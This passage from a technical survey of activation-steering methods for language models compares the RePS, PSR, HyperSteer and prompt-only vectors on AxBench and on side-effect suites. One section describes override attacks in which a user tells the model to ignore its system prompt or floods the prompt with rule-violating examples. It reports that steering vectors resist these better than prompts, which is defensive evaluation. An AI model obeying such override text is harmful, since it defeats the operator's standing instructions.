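Wu and colleagues suggested that joint learning of detection and steering "may be the key to advancement" when ReFT-r1 was the only vector to come near finetuning. Their best evidence was the comparison with SSV, which has the language-modelling objective but no detector. If a vector with no detector can beat ReFT-r1, that comparison gives their suggestion little support.

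SSV's scores may have been low partly because of how *AxBench* scaled it. The benchmark exempted SSV from its unit-length rule because Wu and colleagues found a unit-length SSV hard to steer with. But at test time it still multiplied the vector by the steering factor and by the concept's largest activation, which is itself a dot product with the vector. Suppose an SSV has length 25 and the hidden states reach 2 units along its direction. The largest activation is then 50, so a steering factor of 1 adds 50 times the vector, whereas training added the vector unscaled. The tested strengths may therefore all have been outside the useful range. This is a conjecture, but it would explain scores as low as 0.001 better than a bad direction would.

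Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a constant vector on likelihood alone, at layer 20 of both models, without sampling factors over a range. It scored 0.504 and 0.633, practically the same as ReFT-r1's 0.509 and 0.630. They describe it as closely resembling ReFT-r1 except for the rule that sets the push during training. So here too, that rule and the penalty on stray activations seem to contribute almost nothing to steering.

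The comparison between the plain vector and ReFT-r1 isn't controlled, though. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched 72 combinations of settings for each pairing of method and objective and picked the one with the best steering score, but they took ReFT-r1's scores from the earlier paper, which had tuned for detection. The methods that appear in both papers with the same objective give a rough idea of how much the new procedure raised scores. LoReFT's average rose from 0.741 to 0.751, and LoRA's from 0.615 to 0.640. The plain vector's average of 0.650 is 0.107 above ReFT-r1's, so better tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, unless it helps rank-1 vectors much more. Nobody in this line of work has reported ReFT-r1 with sampled factors and the same search, which would make the comparison controlled.

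Joint training is still useful for getting a detector. As a recipe for better steering, however, the evidence now goes against it.

### Preferences with a reference model: BiPO

The language-modelling objective uses only the responses that contain the concept and never compares them with what the model would otherwise have written. Much of the final training of chat models uses such comparisons, raising the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that steering vectors performed worse without them.

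Cao and colleagues had applied the idea to steering vectors in 2024, in bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). Each training example has an instruction x, an ordinary response y, and a steered response yᶜ that contains the concept. With p for the unedited model and p_w for the edited one, BiPO computes

Δ = log [p_w(yᶜ | x) / p(yᶜ | x)] − log [p_w(y | x) / p(y | x)]

and minimises

−log σ(dβΔ),

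where σ is the sigmoid function, β is 0.1, and d is a random sign. When d is 1, the edit adds the vector and training favours the steered response. When d is −1, the edit subtracts the vector and training favours the ordinary one. A single vector thus learns to promote the concept in one direction and to suppress it in the other.

Both terms of Δ measure change from the unedited model, which serves as a reference. This works well for mild preferences but badly for a concept unrelated to the question. Suppose the unedited model gives the steered response a log probability of −200 and the ordinary one −60. If the edit changes these to −150 and −80, then Δ = 50 + 20 = 70, and the loss is −log σ(7), or 0.0009, so further training can reduce it very little. Yet the ordinary response is still e⁷⁰ times more probable than the steered one, so the edited model will hardly ever mention the concept.

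This fits the results, in which rank-1 BiPO vectors scored between 0.173 and 0.217 at the four sites, less than a third of the plain vector's average. Wu, Yu and colleagues had expected BiPO to fail at drastic changes of behaviour, such as making a model bring the Golden Gate Bridge into everything. But they implemented this competing method themselves and trained it only at a factor of 1, although they considered sampled factors important for every other method. This could explain some of BiPO's deficit.

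### RePS, term by term

Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) was proposed to replace earlier training objectives. Its training data come from *AxBench*, with an ordinary response added for each instruction that already had a steered one. This gives 72 pairs of responses per concept. In one pair, the instruction is to list minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling. The ordinary response only lists houses, while the steered one compares them to slot machines, roulette chips and card games.

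RePS has a positive half, in which the edit adds the vector with a sampled factor, and a negative half, in which the edit removes the direction. The positive half computes

Δ⁺ = β⁺ · (1/|yᶜ|) log p_w(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) log p_w(y | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Dividing by length turns each log probability into an average per token. Without it, a long response would look worse than a short one simply because it has more tokens to predict.

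The probabilities of the unedited model no longer appear as a baseline, so nothing holds the edited model close to it. They do appear in the weight

β⁺ = max(log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x), 1),

which is large when the unedited model finds the steered response much less likely than the ordinary one. "Reference-free" therefore means free of the penalty, not free of the reference model, which has to score both responses once.

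The negative half has the same form with the roles reversed:

Δ⁻ = β⁻ · (1/|y|) log p₀(y | x) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p₀(yᶜ | x).

Here p₀ is the model with the direction removed from every hidden state whose coordinate along it is positive. The weight β⁻ is the mirror image of β⁺, and since the steered response is nearly always the less likely of the two, it is nearly always 1. The total loss is

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

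The negative half rewards a vector whose removal makes the steered response hard to predict without affecting the ordinary response. Removal can only have this effect if the hidden states of texts about the concept have a component along the vector.

It is worth putting numbers into these formulas. Take the two responses from the BiPO example and let each have 100 tokens. The unedited averages are −2.0 per token for the steered response and −0.6 for the ordinary one, and β⁺ is 200 − 60 = 140. If the edit changes the averages to −1.5 and −0.8, then

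Δ⁺ = 140 × (−1.5) + 0.8 = −209.2,

and the loss from the positive half is about 209. Unlike BiPO's, it is nowhere near zero, so training keeps pushing. But almost all of it comes from the steered response, whose average counts 140 times as much as the ordinary one's. As written, then, the positive half is nearly the language-modelling loss again, except that it gives more weight to examples in which the steered response was less plausible to begin with.

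The negative half contributes much less to the loss. If removing the direction has no effect yet, Δ⁻ is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the loss is 0.22, so improving this half can lower the total by at most 0.22. Wu, Yu and colleagues still kept negative steering after comparing scores with and without it. They found that RePS and language modelling give vectors with high cosine similarity for the same concept, as expected if the two losses are as close as this arithmetic suggests. They leave a deeper understanding of why RePS beats language modelling to future work.

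### How well RePS steers

The table shows the steering scores of the rank-1 vectors. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B are newer and larger models from the same family.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
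| Language modelling, sampled factors | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |

RePS has the best rank-1 score in every column, and at layer 10 of the smallest model it beats prompting. On the four Gemma-2 sites it averages 0.720, against 0.650 for language modelling and 0.543 for ReFT-r1. Replacing ReFT-r1 with a plain vector trained by language modelling with sampled factors therefore improved the average more than changing the objective to RePS did. Steering at layer 31 is still much worse than prompting under every objective.

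On the Gemma-3 models, the gain over language modelling shrinks to 0.011 and 0.041. Each score is an average over only 100 concepts from a single training run, so the smaller gain could easily be noise. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the margins may be narrow because they ran a more extensive search on the larger models, which improved every method.

The hyperparameter search may also have affected the margins on Gemma-2. It tested each setting on only three concepts. For RePS, it selected batches of 6 examples and 18 passes through the data, or 216 updates. For language modelling, it selected 36 updates for the 2B model and 72 for the 9B model. The search was fair in that both objectives had the same options, but testing on so few concepts can easily miss the best setting for one objective.

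The Gemma-3 columns aren't comparable with the others. Wu, Yu and colleagues raised the limit on response length from 128 tokens to 768, the length at which prompting did best on average. *AxBench* takes training instructions from each concept's own genre but tests every concept on general requests. For Gemma-3, they corrected this mismatch by taking all the training instructions from the general pool. Scores had differed considerably between text, code and mathematics concepts, and the mismatch doesn't affect prompting, which involves no training. The search also chose the layer from seven candidates, some of which were far easier to steer than others.

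RePS still falls short of prompting, reaching 83% of prompting's score on the 12B model and 82% on the 27B model, the same as at layer 20 of the two older models. The gap doesn't widen with model size, whereas ReFT-r1's did. The RePS objective can also train rank-4 edits, but the results are less consistent.

### Suppressing a concept

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a vector that promotes a concept could also suppress it when applied with a negative factor. They had a language model rewrite the test instructions to elicit the concept, then steered with negative factors. The suppression score is calculated like the steering score, except that it replaces the concept mark with 2 minus that mark. They compared steering with a prompt that told the model to avoid anything related to the concept.

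| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Language modelling, sampled factors | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting is clearly the best method for suppressing concepts throughout. RePS does better than language modelling on the Gemma-3 models but slightly worse at all four Gemma-2 sites, which is disappointing because its objective includes a term for the negative case. One reason could be that training removes the direction from hidden states, while the test makes their component along it negative. The language-modelling vector suppresses concepts about as well, even though it was trained without negative factors.

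Vectors have a clearer advantage when a user tries to override the instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules, such as including at least four hashtags or answering only in Spanish, and used programs to check whether a response followed them. The aim was to stop the model from following the rule while the user's message told it to ignore its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation).

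On the 12B model under attack, a system prompt before the user's message scored 0.427, one after it scored 0.171, and the RePS vector scored 0.870. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.275, 0.135 and 0.734. Prompting got worse as the models grew, presumably because a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's better. The user can't tell the model to disregard a steering vector, because the vector isn't part of the text.

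The RePS vector had some of this advantage before the attack, when it scored 1.104 on these rules on the 12B model and the two prompts scored 0.769 and 0.815. The attack lowered the vector's score by 0.234 and the prompts' scores by more.

A second attack filled the prompt with up to 200 questions and answers that violated the system prompt. On the 12B model, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's message and much better than one placed before it. But when the system prompt comes after the message, the model sometimes repeats it to the user.

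The vectors suppressed rules about answering in a certain language and using emojis or exclamation marks, but they worked less well on rules about the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the easier rules lead to text further from what the model normally writes, so the examples provide more training signal.

### Imitating a prompt

Because prompting continued to outperform activation steering, Heyman and Vandeputte used it as the teacher. An instruction in the prompt influences a response only through the hidden states, so it can be treated as an intervention on them. They measured the edit it makes to each token as the difference between the token's hidden states with and without the instruction.

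Their prompt steering replacement (PSR) models approximate these differences with

h + α · ReLU(h·u + b) · w.

The vector w sets the direction of the edit, while the vector u and the number b determine its size for each token from that token's hidden state. The edit has rank 1, but it can be strong on one token and absent on the next, which matches the uneven effect of prompts. For sycophancy, the largest differences fell on sentence boundaries and at points where the response could have become sycophantic or not. During training, α is a judge's score for how strongly the response shows the trait, and afterward it serves as an ordinary steering factor.

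There are two ways to train the formula. The imitation objective minimises the mean squared distance between the hidden states of the edited run and those of the prompted run, at the edited layer and all later ones. The likelihood objective makes the response more probable without matching hidden states. One can also apply the edit at every layer and jointly train separate parameters for each. Heyman and Vandeputte compared every combination with constant vectors at layer 20 of the two Gemma-2 models.

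| Objective | Layers edited | Size of push | 2B | 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | Layer 20 | Constant | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Likelihood | Layer 20 | Per token | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| Imitation | Layer 20 | Constant | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Imitation | Layer 20 | Per token | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Likelihood | All | Constant | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Likelihood | All | Per token | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| Imitation | All | Constant | 0.783 | 1.053 |
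| Imitation | All | Per token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | – | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The last PSR model in the table is the only version that beats prompting on both test sets, and in May 2026 Heyman and Vandeputte could call it the state of the art on them. When they compared responses of equal coherence, it also beat prompting at instilling traits such as sycophancy in three other models, by about one point out of 100 on two of them and 12 points on the third.

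PSR's lead over prompting on *AxBench* comes from expressing the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, the concept score rose from 0.719 with prompting to 1.064 with PSR, while the score for relevance to the instruction fell from 1.760 to 1.427. On the larger model, the concept score rose by 0.147 and the relevance score fell by 0.115. Some of the advantage may come from choosing the steering strength, since PSR has a factor that can be adjusted for each concept, which prompting lacks.

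The method also needs a separate w, u and b for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, or about 120,000 numbers per concept, while ReFT-r1 needs only a single steering vector of 2,304 numbers.

Among the single-layer edits, imitation with a constant vector reached 0.903 on the larger model, about the same as RePS at 0.892, although imitation needs no preference pairs. On the smaller model it reached only 0.311. The larger model follows the instruction much better itself, so there is more to imitate, but this can't fully explain the difference, because imitation at all layers worked well on both models.

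Token-specific strength, the method's rationale, has a mixed record here. It helped with likelihood training at a single layer, made no difference with imitation training at one layer of the larger model, and lowered the score with likelihood training at all layers of the smaller one. Wu, Yu and colleagues had also tried learning a separate factor for each token and found no significant gain. The evidence is stronger on other tests, such as following instructions to write in lowercase or answer in German. Gemma-2-9B followed 13.4% of these formatting and language instructions with a constant vector at one layer and 66.1% with the token-specific version.

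With prompting, the same model followed 85.7% of those instructions, more than with any PSR model. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the distance between the edited and the prompted hidden states, so a rank-1 edit evidently can't reproduce everything that such an instruction does. With both the instruction in the prompt and a token-specific edit at one layer, the model followed 93.1%.

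### Predicting a vector from a description

All these methods need examples and a training run for each new concept. Wu and colleagues had already tried to avoid this in *AxBench* by training a generator that turns a concept's description into a ReFT-r1 vector. The generated vectors scored 0.415 and 0.466 on the two Gemma-2 models, lower than ordinary ReFT-r1 vectors did at layer 20.

They also transferred vectors from one model to the other with an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. Such a map works even though the two models' hidden states differ in size. The transferred vectors scored 0.444 and 0.541. The two models apparently arrange many concepts in similar ways, but they come from the same developer and family, so this is only weak evidence about unrelated models.

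*HYPERSTEER*, by Sun and colleagues, develops the generator into a much larger system. It is a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as the parameters of another model. Sun and colleagues start from a copy of the model they want to steer, train its weights, and add a small network that turns the final hidden state of the description into a steering vector. They built three versions:

- The "no context" version reads only the description, so each concept gets one fixed vector.
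- The "in context learning" version reads the description followed by the user's prompt.
- The "cross attention" version reads the description and, at each of its own layers, also draws on the hidden states that the steered model computes for the user's prompt.

Sun and colleagues trained the network with the language-modelling objective on up to 16,000 concepts, with 72 instructions each. They then tested it on new instructions for 500 of those concepts, and on another 500 concepts left out of training.

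| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Cross attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| In context learning | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| No context | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |

The cross-attention version steers better on concepts outside its training set than ReFT-r1 does when trained on each concept. It matches prompting on the concepts it was trained on, but on new ones it reaches 80% and 86% of prompting's score on the two models. On the larger model, even the no-context version steers unseen concepts as well as ReFT-r1 steers concepts it was trained on. The seen and unseen concepts are different sets, but prompting scores about the same on both, so neither set is much easier.

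Each tenfold increase in the number of training concepts added roughly the same amount to the score on unseen concepts. In a small test on the 2B model, starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones lowered the score from 0.733 to 0.601 on seen concepts and from 0.623 to 0.582 on unseen ones.

The training objective made little difference, at least for the no-context version. The network trained to reproduce existing ReFT-r1 vectors, much as the *AxBench* generator does, scored 0.511 on seen concepts and 0.375 on unseen ones, compared with 0.517 and 0.340 for the language-modelling objective. The test covered only ten concepts, so these differences are too small to favour either objective. Letting the vector depend on the user's prompt produced a much larger gain.

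The cross-attention network produces a different vector for every prompt, so a concept no longer has one direction that a person could inspect once and reuse. The vectors for one concept remain similar to each other, but they also share components with the vectors for other concepts. Sun and colleagues attribute this overlap to common features of the prompts.

Training becomes cheaper per concept as the number of concepts grows. Sun and colleagues measured the computation needed to match ReFT-r1's loss and fitted the curve

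87.7 + 1521 · e^(−0.0034c)

to it, in trillions of operations per concept, for a training set of c concepts. ReFT-r1 takes about 666 for each. By this formula the hypernetwork becomes the cheaper option at about 280 concepts, and at 16,000 it needs about an eighth of the computation. For someone who wants ten vectors, it would need more than twice as much.

Using the network takes more compute than using a stored vector. The largest version has almost exactly as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B, so steering a prompt requires running a second model of the same size to produce the vector. The extra compute is reasonable for a service that has to handle arbitrary requests, but hard to justify for a handful of fixed concepts.

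The network had probably also trained on concepts similar to many of the "unseen" ones, because both sets come from the same lists of SAE descriptions, which often include several narrow versions of one concept. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited in scope and say that adding more complex concepts is a priority for later work. Until someone tests the network on descriptions that people write for their own purposes, its scores on unseen concepts are best read as an upper estimate.

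## Steering strength and its side effects

Using a steering vector requires choosing a strength. Steering too weakly leaves the response unchanged and steering too strongly ruins it, so a steering score partly reflects how well the strength was chosen. The score also doesn't measure most of what strong steering can damage, such as arithmetic and factual knowledge.

### Three meanings of strength

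"Strength" can mean the steering factor the user sets, the length of the vector the edit adds, or the size of the effect on the output. The factor alone doesn't determine the length, and the length alone doesn't determine the effect.

Methods convert the steering factor into a vector length in different ways. For ReFT-r1, the length is the factor times the concept's largest activation, so a factor of 1.6 and an activation of 60 add a vector of length 96. For RePS, the length is the factor times the vector's learned length, so a factor of 12 and a learned length of 25 add a vector of length 300. The activation of 60 and the learned length of 25 are illustrative, but the factors are the ones Yang and colleagues selected for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma-2-2B, they selected a lower factor for ReFT-r1 (1.0) and a higher one for RePS (14).

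The effect of a steering vector of a given length depends on the hidden state it is added to. Adding a vector of length 100 to a perpendicular hidden state turns the state by 45 degrees if the state's length is 100, but by only 11 degrees if it is 500. Hidden states get longer with depth, and their lengths differ between models. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Bao and colleagues sampled training factors from 20 to 200, ten times as large as those for the two Gemma-2 models. When they tried 60 to 600, the score of a plain vector trained by language modelling fell from 0.798 to about 0.406, and that of RePS fell from 0.947 to about 0.555.

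The effect of a given steering factor also depends on the direction. Later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another, and some concepts need stronger steering because the model would rarely mention them otherwise. Comparing two methods, layers or concepts at the same factor is therefore a poor way to judge which is better.

### What happens as the factor rises

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues plotted the average concept and instruction scores at each of the 14 steering factors. Raising the factor always lowered the instruction score. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, probably because very strong steering makes the text so incoherent that the judge can no longer find the concept in it. In the later layers, the concept score mostly kept rising. A late edit affects fewer layers, so it may just make the model repeat words associated with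 the concept.

Wu and colleagues also plotted the concept score against the instruction score, which avoids the problem of unequal factors. Each method traces a curve as its factor rises, so methods can be compared at the same instruction score. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given instruction score, so its lead over DiffMean and the other vectors in *AxBench* doesn't come from a favorable choice of factor.

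However, the plot leaves out fluency and averages over concepts that may need very different steering factors. Suppose that at some factor, one concept scores 2 for expression and 0 for the instruction, while another scores 0 and 2. Both responses have failed, but the averages are 1 and 1, which looks like a moderate compromise.

The instruction score is also a weak measure of answer quality. In the prompt that Yang and colleagues reprint, the judge is told to score only whether the response is related to the instruction's topic, regardless of coherence or informativeness, so a wrong solution to a word problem can get full marks. The frontier shows how much of the concept a method can add before the response drifts off topic, but a different test is needed to measure whether the model can still reason.

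### Choosing the factor

AxBench's scores are fair in the sense that they exclude the responses used to choose each concept's steering factor. An oracle score is the best factor's score on the same responses used to find it, which a user could not reproduce on new instructions.

The difference can be large when there are few instructions. Suppose three factors are equally good, and each response has a 40% chance of scoring 1.5 and otherwise scores 0. The true average is 0.6 for all three, but if we test each factor on five instructions and report the highest average, we should expect about 0.87. The extra 0.27 is due to luck, so an oracle score favours methods with many factors to try.

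Yang and colleagues chose a single steering factor for each method on the same data they used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the scores. The inflation should be tiny, because each factor's average covers thousands of responses. Using a single factor probably lowers the scores by more than that, since it steers some concepts too weakly and others too strongly. This lowers scores most for methods whose best factor varies a lot between concepts.

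Choosing a factor for each concept takes a lot of work, though, because the user has to generate and judge responses at every candidate factor for every new vector. It also requires a judge and suitable test instructions, which someone deploying a vector may not have.

### Training the factor with the direction

In May 2026, Bao and colleagues proposed learning the factor α together with the direction v, so that the trained vector can be used as is. The edit is still h + αv. Because α and v are multiplied together, a bad pair of learning rates can make αv explode or leave one of the two almost untrained.

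They analyse a single training step. If it changes α by Δα and v by Δv, the added vector αv changes by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv.

The analysis requires all three terms to keep a steady size as the width d of the hidden state grows. The usual optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients so that each parameter changes by roughly its learning rate at each step. The last term is then about as large as the product of the two learning rates, which stays constant only if one rate shrinks as fast as the other grows. The parameters' starting values must also not grow faster than the learning rates.

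The steering strength α starts at β√d, and each entry of the steering vector v is drawn at random with variance λ/d, where β and λ are constants to tune. Gemma-2-2B has a hidden dimension d of 2,304, so √d is 48. With β = 2 and λ = 1, α starts at 96 and v has a length of about 1, so the vector added at the start of training has a random direction and a length of about 96.

The theory predicts how the settings should scale with width, but not their values. In the final experiments, the direction's learning rate was 0.04 or 0.08, while the factor's ranged from 0.01 to 20. Each model and layer therefore still needs one search. Bao and colleagues estimate that their search takes up to 768 more runs than the older procedure's, but that their method saves runs overall after about 55 vectors. The estimate counts a full training run as equal to trying one factor on a finished vector, which may unfairly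 favor their method.

Joint training works at least as well as choosing a factor afterwards. With the language-modelling objective, it raised the steering score from 0.663 to 0.736 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, from 0.788 to 0.821 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.798 to 0.919 on Qwen2.5-32B. With the positive half of the RePS objective, the changes were much smaller (0.756 to 0.769, 0.892 to 0.886, and 0.947 to 0.982). The older Gemma scores come from the RePS paper, so a new search over settings may explain some of the gains. Even so, testing 14 factors on every new vector seems unnecessary. Bao and colleagues didn't test ReFT-r1.

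### Editing only the prompt

Bao and colleagues' second change is a prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), which acts only on the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. A normal steering vector acts on every token, including those the model writes, so the disturbance continues throughout the response.

Editing the hidden states of four prompt tokens can influence a long response because the model attends to those tokens whenever it generates a new one. LoReFT already worked this way, which may be one reason it damages fluency so little.

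In tests on ten concepts, editing the whole prompt gave the highest concept scores but the lowest or joint-lowest steering scores. Editing only the first tokens expressed the concept weakly, presumably because those tokens mark the format of the conversation and the model makes little use of them. Editing two tokens at each end of the prompt worked best overall, and editing four at each end did slightly worse. Users can't convert an ordinary vector just by applying it to fewer tokens, because the best directions for the two kinds of edit differ.

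On the full benchmark, PrOSV with the positive half of the RePS objective scored 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102 on the three models, higher than the jointly trained full-sequence vectors. Prompting scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060. PrOSV's lead on Qwen2.5-32B is based on 100 concepts and one random seed, so it could be noise.

The larger differences appear in tests of general ability. Bao and colleagues applied the jointly trained vectors for 50 concepts and tested the models on shortened versions of two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on both tests and the steering score on the word problems, using vectors trained on the positive half of the RePS objective.

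| Model and method | MMLU | GSM8K | Steering score on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 54.0 | 79.0 | – |
| Prompting | 53.7 | 61.0 | 1.03 |
| Every token edited | 37.8 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| Four prompt tokens edited | 51.3 | 50.3 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | 74.0 | 93.0 | – |
| Prompting | 62.1 | 88.6 | 1.33 |
| Every token edited | 41.3 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| Four prompt tokens edited | 56.2 | 66.8 | 0.58 |
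| Qwen2.5-32B, unsteered | 74.0 | 97.0 | – |
| Prompting | 63.8 | 93.4 | 1.47 |
| Every token edited | 39.2 | 6.9 | 0.90 |
| Four prompt tokens edited | 59.2 | 79.2 | 1.08 |

Editing every token almost eliminated the models' ability to solve word problems. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 97% to 7%, but its responses still had a steering score of 0.90, because the score is based on the concept, topic and fluency, not on whether the arithmetic is correct. Multiple-choice scores fell less, probably because solving a word problem takes many steps and the edit disturbs each one.

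Even prompting lowered the models' accuracy on the word problems by 4 to 18 points, so some loss is unavoidable. PrOSV lowered it by 18 to 29 points. On the two Gemma models, part of PrOSV's advantage over the full-sequence edit comes from steering less. The test prompts are about 1,000 tokens long, so editing four tokens has less influence, as reflected in the scores of 0.39 and 0.58. Qwen2.5-32B was the only model on which PrOSV both led to better expression of the concept and preserved more accuracy.

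Unlike ordinary RePS vectors, these full-sequence vectors were trained with learned factors and without the negative half of the objective. Ordinary RePS vectors probably have the same problem, but they weren't tested in this experiment.

One advantage of editing the full sequence is that the steering is hard to override. When gpt-4o-mini rewrote the test instructions to tell the model to avoid the concept, vectors applied to every token at full strength held up best, and prompting held up worst. Reducing the vectors' factors to 80% or 50% preserved more general ability but made them easier to override. PrOSV balanced general ability and resistance to overriding better.

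Bao and colleagues also calculate that, for a 20-token prompt and a 128-token response, PrOSV needs 37 times less arithmetic than editing the full sequence. The saving hardly matters, because by their figures even the full-sequence edit adds only about 0.00003% to the computation needed to run a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Side effects across eleven measures

Bao and colleagues tested two abilities. The October 2026 suite by Yang and colleagues measures eleven kinds of side effect, and the methods it covers include both ReFT-r1 and RePS. Besides the instruction and fluency marks, it covers:

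- general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE) and easy mathematics problems;
- exact compliance with formatting instructions (IFEval);
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias;
- the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and the share of harmless ones that it refuses.

The suite expresses each change as a fraction of its measure's full range and averages the eleven results, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. The less resource-intensive tests use all 500 AxBench concepts, and the more intensive ones use 50.

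For nearly every method, the composite rose with the concept score. PSR at all layers, the strongest method in the suite, raised the concept score by 1.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

Prompting's lead over the steering methods could depend on weighting the composite's measures equally, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat prompting on both the concept score and the composite. When all weightings were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws on each model produced no such method. That share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger when the weights were concentrated on a few measures. A user who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting on both scores.

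Steering is still useful for someone who needs more of a concept than prompting can produce, but it has side effects.

The price differs greatly between vectors. The next table gives results on Gemma-2-9B for 50 concepts, as changes from the unsteered model.

| Method | Factor | Gain in concept mark | Loss in instruction mark | Loss in fluency mark | Gain in steering score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
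| Prompting | – | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| PSR, all layers | 2.5 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |
| PSR, one layer | 2.5 | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 | 0.935 |
| RePS | 12 | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.142 | 0.879 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.6 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 | 0.576 |
| DiffMean | 1.2 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 | 0.346 |

ReFT-r1 no longer offers the best trade-off between steering strength and side effects. RePS expressed the concept more strongly and lowered the other two scores less. Single-layer PSR added about as much of the concept as ReFT-r1, with roughly a third of the loss in instruction score. The advantage of RePS is less clear on Gemma-2-2B, where it had a higher concept score than ReFT-r1 but lost more on instructions.

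Yang and colleagues also kept these factors fixed and gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1's gain in the concept mark barely changed, from 0.683 in English to an average of 0.671 in the other languages. Its loss on instructions rose from 0.319 to 0.562, and its loss of fluency nearly doubled. In the other languages, ReFT-r1 kept 66% of its English gain in steering score on the smaller model and 61% on the larger one, compared with 57% and 76% for RePS and 100% and 95% for prompting. A strength that suits English instructions can evidently be too high for instructions in other languages, even when the concept appears about as strongly in the output.

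On MMLU, a few methods raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at low steering factors, but the gain disappeared or turned into a loss when the direction was reversed. If any small disturbance helped, reversing the direction wouldn't matter. Yang and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the concept's direction overlaps with something the test depends on.

Different measures don't always rank the same methods as worst. On the larger model, most measures gave similar rankings, but the rate of refusing harmless requests was only weakly, or negatively, correlated with most of the others, so a knowledge test alone would not show whether a vector had made the model refuse too often.

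### One fixed strength under changing prompts

A deployed vector has to work on unanticipated prompts, usually at one strength. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this situation. The four methods it tests are contrastive activation addition (CAA, which is DiffMean applied to matched pairs), two versions of PCA, and inference-time intervention (ITI), a 2023 method for making models more truthful. It does not test ReFT-r1 or RePS.

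The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about eight behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination, refusal and power-seeking. It runs each method with a range of steering factors on several calibration sets, takes a fixed quantile of the results at each factor, and selects the factor where that quantile is highest. It then keeps that factor fixed for three tests, called gates, which check whether the method controls the behaviour on ordinary prompts, whether the model keeps its general ability, and whether control persists when the prompt changes.

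Many methods had trouble producing the target behavior. On the hallucination questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the target answer 58% of the time without steering, 84% with CAA and 88% with ITI, but only 28% with either version of PCA. CAA did not change the rate for Llama-2-13B-Chat (58% before and after) and changed it by only four points for Qwen2.5-7B. CAA only slightly reduced the Llama models' general ability, while the PCA versions caused larger and more consistent losses.

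For the third gate, Ding and colleagues change the prompt by adding a role description, rephrasing the template, or translating or encoding the question. With CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding a role lowered the average probability of the target answer on the hallucination questions from 0.78 to 0.67. The unsteered model's average was 0.59, so the role removed more than half of the gain from steering, assuming it left that baseline unchanged. Rephrasing the template did less harm. On Qwen2.5-7B, where steering had little effect to begin with, both changes made almost no difference.

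The rule for choosing the factor is based only on control, not general ability, so it may select a larger factor than a careful user would. This makes the second gate harder to pass. A fixed factor is still a reasonable model of deployment, and the results are a reason for caution about simple vectors. It is unknown whether trained vectors such as RePS are more robust to these changes, but their losses in other languages suggest a similar weakness.

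### Which concepts can be steered reliably

Averages also hide concepts for which steering fails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looked for the cause in the training data of simple steering vectors, but did not test ReFT-r1 or RePS. It examined the separation between positive and negative states and the differences within matched pairs. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their mean describes none of them well, and a single vector can't work equally well for every prompt.

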